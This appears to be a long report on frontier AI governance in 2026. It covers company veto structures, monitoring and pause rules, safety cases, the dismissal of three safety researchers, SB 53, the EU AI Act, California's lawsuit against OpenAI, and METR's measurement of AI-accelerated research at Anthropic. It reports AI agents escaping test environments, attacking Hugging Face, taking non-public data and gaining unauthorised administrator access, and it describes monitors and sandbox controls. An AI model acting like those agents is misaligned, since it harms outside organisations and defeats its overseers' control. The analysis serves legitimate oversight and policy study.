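OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, keeps the Preparedness Framework as its foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, staff report on a model's abilities and safeguards to the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept a risk that the group advised against. Under the 2023 trial version, leadership could also decide without the group,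 so the group could not block a launch by withholding its advice.

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that when OpenAI made it an independent board committee, it gained the power to delay a release until the model met certain safety criteria. But its members are directors who don't follow each test, so they depend on hearing about a problem in time. If the advisory group asked for two more weeks of testing and Altman decided to launch the next morning, the committee could prevent the launch only if someone told it that night. In the European Union, the board of OpenAI Ireland also oversees these risks, but the framework does not specify whether that board could block a launch.

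The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded by a panel of seven experts, recommended in July that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group. Leaders face the most commercial pressure just before a launch, when the group's advice matters most. The best argument for keeping the override is that someone has to weigh the drawbacks of delay and take responsibility for the decision, whereas advisers with a veto might block too many releases. A veto would also have little effect if the chief executive could replace the people who used it. OpenAI could keep the override but require leaders to tell the board committee immediately when they use it.

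OpenAI has since described the advisory group's role more loosely. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, the company wrote that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. But it said only that OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The division of power may change again, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

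### Decision-makers at the other companies

Anthropic has done more than its competitors to make one person responsible for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. However, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is part of the management whose plans the officer must judge. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether to deploy it.

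The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors, so its main influence over releases is indirect. The Trust and the board must sometimes approve risk reports, but these cover the whole company rather than the launch of a particular model.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a warning level: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not make clear which of them had final authority. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that it was still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. An outsider could not tell whether a council's rejection of a safety case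 would stop a launch or whether Google's executives could overrule it.

The institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and bring in independent auditors. Its summary includes no company replies to the recommendations for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though both companies had answered its survey.

Meta's framework names the people who can approve a model for deployment but describes their powers in two ways. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a model, so one of them could approve a model that the other would have rejected. Another puts the Director in charge of the process but requires approval from the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director and would have the final say. The same two people also assign the risk level that determines which safeguards the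 model needs.

Amazon's framework requires its evaluation team to report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and lawyers. This gets the result to people outside the model team early, but the company's own senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the widest gap between typical and best practice in governance. The median company scored 20%, but one that copied the strongest commitment on each point would score 75%. The study suggests that the gap may exist because companies can borrow governance arrangements from other industries, whereas methods for measuring AI risk are still new.

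### Stopping work without an executive

Training can go wrong too quickly for a committee to meet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI announced in August. Classifiers monitor a model's internal activity as it generates each piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

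Under this rule, work stops when staff are unsure, whereas the June test continued after an alert. The rule covers all reinforcement-learning training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August, it has also covered any use of Astra models with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Under this rule, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is a long time for agents as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face. The rule also applies only to misconduct by a model already running, so it does not help decide whether to launch a model whose test scores are ambiguous.

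### Safety cases before training continues

Most of these checks apply after a model has shown a worrying ability or done something wrong. A safety case is made before then, and the decision-maker can refuse to go ahead if its argument is weak. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, because safeguards would contain it if it tried, or because it is unlikely to try. The first argument does not apply to a model that can break into well-defended networks, so its developer has to rely on the other two.

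In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, which makes safety arguments for AI less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

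OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details. Under the guidelines, staff and AI agents who want a model to behave as intended should look for and fix training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits that would block the training run. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to conceal its thinking.

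To contain the model, staff should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes using versions of the model saved during training. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Live monitoring should catch known types of misbehaviour, alert someone on call and pause the run if nobody responds in time.

The approval process is described in a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. It works as follows:

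1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team must respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
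5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, OpenAI immediately starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

This gives safety staff more power than they have under the Preparedness Framework, because the head of safety could stop a run alone. If three reviewers each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw and judged independently, at least one would spot it 7 times out of 8. In practice they would all read the same document and could easily miss whatever it leaves out. The dissenting report is meant to reduce that risk, provided its writer can criticise a colleague's project without suffering for it.

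All the named reviewers are senior OpenAI employees, and those who lead research have a strong interest in continuing the run. OpenAI tries to change that incentive by making the leader of a run directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by including safety in performance reviews.

The guidelines cover reinforcement-learning training but not internal or external deployment, so they do not give anyone a veto over a launch. In November, OpenAI did list safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said its first outside assessments would complement them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

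### Reporting a problem from inside

A formal review can fail if reviewers don't receive the right evidence, and employees are often the first to notice what is missing. In September, OpenAI began letting any employee flag a suspected AI incident for its safety and alignment teams to review. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company will publicly disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations.

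Employees also need a way to report the people in charge. Meta is developing a way for staff to report violations of its framework confidentially or anonymously, and promises explicit protection against retaliation. But every report will ultimately reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who also approve deployments, as well as an internal governance team. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy handled this better. Staff could report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

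A good whistleblowing policy may not be enough to make people feel safe raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's policy reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising Meta.

Executives can also ignore a warning. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top OpenAI executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the workers said no extra security followed. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper, which had seen the messages, that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for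 them. That reply doesn't address the complaint, since these employees had already reached the people with the power to act.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued that launching so quickly left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

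### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The newspaper reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

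The researchers gave their side a week later. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, the company's contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

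Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni and Korbak both said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, though Korbak wrote in his own post that this was the stated reason and his warnings were the real one. Wang argued that the dismissals would discourage remaining staff from raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups.

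OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They declined to discuss individual cases further.

According to both accounts, contact with outside evaluators was involved. The accounts differ on whether the researchers broke the rules during that contact and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. In its October statements, OpenAI did not say what the information was, who received it, which rule applied or whether anyone had authorised its disclosure. In their letter, the three researchers denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it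 has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. All three had been discussing AI risks on social media, and on 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. He feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still chose METR as an assessor in November, though for less work than METR had proposed. None of this rules out retaliation, because a company can tolerate public criticism and still punish an employee for what he tells an investigator.

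The dismissals could discourage reporting, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to outside groups. That account is second-hand and comes from someone in a dispute with OpenAI. But an employee who doesn't know which conversations broke the rules may reasonably avoid all of them, including those that evaluators need.

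The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The Safety and Security Committee already hears some disputes from outside evaluators. It could examine the confidential evidence and state publicly whether the three fired researchers had broken a clear rule and whether OpenAI had applied that rule to other staff in the same way.

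## What the law requires and who can enforce it

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company can therefore break the law by departing from its own framework, even if no other rule forbids what it did. A California court can find a violation even if the company's board decided that the departure was justified. In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

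### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

SB 53 lists subjects that a company's framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The company decides what to promise on each, and the law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

How much the state can enforce therefore depends on the company's wording. If Meta launched a model that had reached Meta's 75% limit on hacking exercises without running the harder tests it promised, the state could point to a broken rule. OpenAI promised only that it "may solicit" outside advice, so it could comply without asking anyone.

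A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. SB 53 requires it to review the framework every year and to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped most of its commitment to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented it from doing so.

Other duties apply regardless of what the framework contains. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Roughly every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, which the public does not see. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the original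 for five years.

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

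Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, failing to report an incident or making materially false statements about its risks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company publicly found to have broken its safety rules might lose more money from departing customers than from the fine.

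The attorney general can act on a breach only after learning of it. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* noted in September 2025 that this would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers inside the company, because legislators had just removed a requirement for third-party audits. They had also removed a provision making companies liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models. Liability had been the most disputed part of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

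SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents when they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. Private evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients. If Korbak or Balesni had given METR evidence of a danger, this part of the law would not clearly have protected them, though it could have protected them if they had given the same evidence to the attorney general.

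### New York, Illinois and two more California bills

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents much sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Because the office is permanent, it can question developers before an incident occurs, which may make it less dependent on whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

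Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California removed. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a promised test even if no employee reported it. The audits will be much less useful if companies can choose a lenient auditor or restrict what the auditor reads, as the disputes over embedded evaluators showed.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with who should check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would have given companies a strong reason to seek outside review, but certifiers might have been lenient to win developers' business. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

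Companies object to facing a different set of rules in each state. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under SB 53 as enacted, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but a developer cannot use such compliance to replace its whole framework.

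### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates the model directly. The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Most large developers rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements by other means. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework, sends it to the Commission's AI Office, and submits a report on each model it places on the market. It has to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where that is needed to reduce systemic risk.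 California's law therefore makes more information public, though the European regulator receives more detail.

The act lets a provider choose between internal and external testing, but the code requires independent external evaluation before release, with two exceptions. A provider may skip it if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one whose risks have already been found acceptable, or if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A provider with a very capable new model cannot easily use the first exception. The second is more worrying, because few organisations are qualified and several of them are already busy working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

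The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Incident reports | Enforcer and maximum penalty |
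|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and comply with it; publish a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general; $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols | 72 hours | Attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks and secure the model; signatories send a framework and model reports to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal of the model |

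Of these enforcers, only the Commission has an explicit power to take a model off the market because of the risk it poses. It can also act without showing that the company broke its own framework.

### Washington's voluntary accord

The US government has no comparable power over the same companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It helped encourage the evaluator programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI, but either company could legally end its programme if it disliked the results.

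Federal duties like California's exist only in proposals such as the FRONTIER Act, but Congress has heard testimony on why they might be needed. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups testified that many developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or try to restrain the models with written instructions.

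The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even without a federal AI law. If a company told customers that it followed a safety procedure and did not, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. For a first offence of this kind, the FTC generally seeks an order to change the practice, and it can seek fines if the company then disobeys. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

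### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

State attorneys general also turned to general consumer law after the Hugging Face attack. In a joint letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was actually isolated. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September.

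On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public officers act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or many people.

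Neither of the two claims is for failing to follow a published framework, though the deception claim comes closest. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. To win on that claim, the state has to show that these assurances were misleading, but it doesn't have to match each failure to a clause in a framework.

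In its nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

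OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His wording makes the number sound worse than the complaint supports. International Business Times UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell how many. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about them.

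That silence is a major part of the dispute. Johnson reports that Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, company blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. An attorney general can ask a court to compel more, an option METR and Redwood did not have when they noticed gaps in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour. He cited its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the attorney general.

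He is right that the problem is shared, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests. But that doesn't rebut the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own oversight. One weak point in the complaint is its claim that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says it learned from its own internal alert, though that alert came after Hugging Face's public announcement.

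The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once and held both companies responsible, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. The requested injunction matters more because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it isolates and monitors models during tests, which would bind the company in a way that its own framework does not. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

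Bonta has not explained why he left SB 53 out of the two claims. One possible reason is that general consumer law fits the facts better. The state may find it easier to prove that OpenAI made misleading assurances than to prove that a cyberattack with no injuries met the definition of a critical safety incident, or that OpenAI failed to do something that loosely worded passages of a framework required.

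### Whether the law rewards vague promises

The first public accusation under SB 53 shows how wording can protect a company. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company treated as high-risk in cybersecurity (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model at that risk level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

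OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that it had no evidence this model could. OpenAI may sincerely have meant that, but its defence relied on an unclear sentence it had written itself. Clearer wording would have settled whether the safeguards were required.

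SB 53 gives companies an incentive to remove specific deadlines from their legal frameworks. A company that finished its evaluations three days late, as Anthropic once did, could face a penalty if its framework set the deadline, but would face none if it had promised only to test "regularly".

Companies can also keep their firmer promises out of the document they write to comply with the law. OpenAI published a separate compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic has one too. If a court treated only the compliance document as the framework that SB 53 makes binding, a company could break a stronger promise made elsewhere without facing the law's penalty. The timing does not prove that OpenAI intended this, and a company with duties in both California and Europe has an ordinary reason to cover them in one document.

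Other evidence suggests that the law is not the main cause of vagueness. Most frameworks were vague before it took effect, and Anthropic attributed its retreat from pausing to competition, not legal risk. Meta has kept precise numbers in its framework even though California can now hold the company to them.

Since SB 53 took effect, Anthropic has also made some of its duties firmer, such as the duty to disclose redactions in its risk reports. A company can easily be sure of keeping this kind of promise because it controls its own paperwork. The promises that have become looser are those to contain models whose abilities nobody yet knows, which a company cannot be sure of keeping. The law probably strengthens companies' existing preference for commitments they fully control.

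Vague wording also carries some legal risk. The California case shows that prosecutors can attack a broad assurance of safety as misleading even if it contains no number. Transformer pointed out that published policies could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care, so a company with a much weaker policy than its rivals might look negligent. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

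Lawmakers could reduce the incentive by setting minimum content that a company cannot delete. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by requiring signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories still choose where to put the tiers, but must specify in advance what result would count as reaching the next one.

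## A threshold declared met: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for progress "dramatically" accelerated by AI. Earlier decisions to treat a threshold as met, such as Anthropic's for known weapons and OpenAI's for cyberattacks, concerned what a particular model could do, whereas this one concerned how fast a whole company was improving its models. The worry, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that if models do more of the research, the next model arrives sooner, and each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement (RSI).

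### How Anthropic defines a doubling

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold under the policy in force since July. It could build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or it could "observe or expect" AI to double the pace at which its models improve, even if people still direct the work. The pace counts as doubled if Anthropic achieves in one year what would have taken two at the baseline rate.

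Anthropic must compare the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy set an earlier version of the threshold at two years' worth of growth in effective training compute within one year, based on the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. A model could also reach the threshold by doing all the work of one entry-level remote researcher. Changing that standard from one junior researcher to the entire research staff clearly made the threshold harder to reach,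 and comparing with the fastest past rate instead of an average probably did too. Both versions let Anthropic act on a forecast.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, and the policy notes that the two are "not the same idea". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She starts from the fact that a model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so their growth rates add:

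growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth from better methods

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speedup has to come from better methods. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four, methods would have to contribute three units, three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

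Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same. Doubling or tripling output would then take four to nine times the labour. She also allows for researchers using up the easiest ideas sooner, which gives a very uncertain estimate of about ten times.

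### What Anthropic reported in August

In its risk report of 14 August, Anthropic judged that it was below the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though ai.rud.is noted that it did so with less conviction than before because the best task-based tests had become saturated.

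Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

METR disagreed about how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate because 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed the figure was so close. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards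 thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

In its May 2026 review of the previous risk report, METR rejected much of Anthropic's evidence but accepted the conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of METR's own tests of the model. In both reviews, METR mainly disputed how well Anthropic had supported its judgement, and in November it also questioned which side of the threshold the company was on.

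### How METR measured the speedup

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to 2.5 full-time researchers, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). They examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews.

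The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, 12 months of progress equals nearly 23 months at the earlier pace.

Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that, with only the public models, someone could argue that progress jumped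 once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

| Estimate | Evidence | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Leading indicators up to July | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private report | Anthropic's own figures up to July | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anthropic's estimate | At least 1.5 times |
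| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Benchmark index without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| METR's measurement, November | Benchmark index with unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | All the evidence METR saw | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's ranges, so the figures cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. When METR varied its method of calculation, the results ranged from 1.1, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The METR staff on the project also disagreed, though most concluded that the pace of progress had probably doubled, according to the summary reprinted by uncutnews.ch.

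The index covers well-specified tasks, whose results graders can check. A model may improve quickly at these but more slowly at deciding which research questions are worth pursuing. According to EconoTimes, the figure could also be too high because Anthropic may have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks, or because its earlier growth may have been unusually slow. Slow earlier growth would be especially problematic because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress before AI contributed much.

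METR could also have underestimated the speedup. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current speedup. METR had no decisive evidence for that share, Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and the company redacted most of METR's reasoning.

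In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra points out that 12 is close to her own estimate of ten, but METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered quickly and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also heard that AI was mainly assisting researchers and had not yet done major model-training work on its own.

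The 80% estimate affects whether the policy's conditions are met. If progress runs at 1.9 times the historical rate, AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, progress would run at about 1.18 times the historical rate. Current progress would therefore be only about 1.6 times the rate Anthropic could expect without AI, and the policy calls for comparisons with both rates. This calculation assumes that the causes add together. A higher estimate of either the speedup or AI's share would bring the 1.6 figure closer to 2.

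Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She had not seen the unredacted report. The public evidence makes her conclusion plausible, but that conclusion depends on how Anthropic applies the two comparisons.

### The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic announced its own conclusion while preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires first filing a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Zinner compared versions of the prospectus and found that Anthropic had changed the relevant passage twice in about two weeks.

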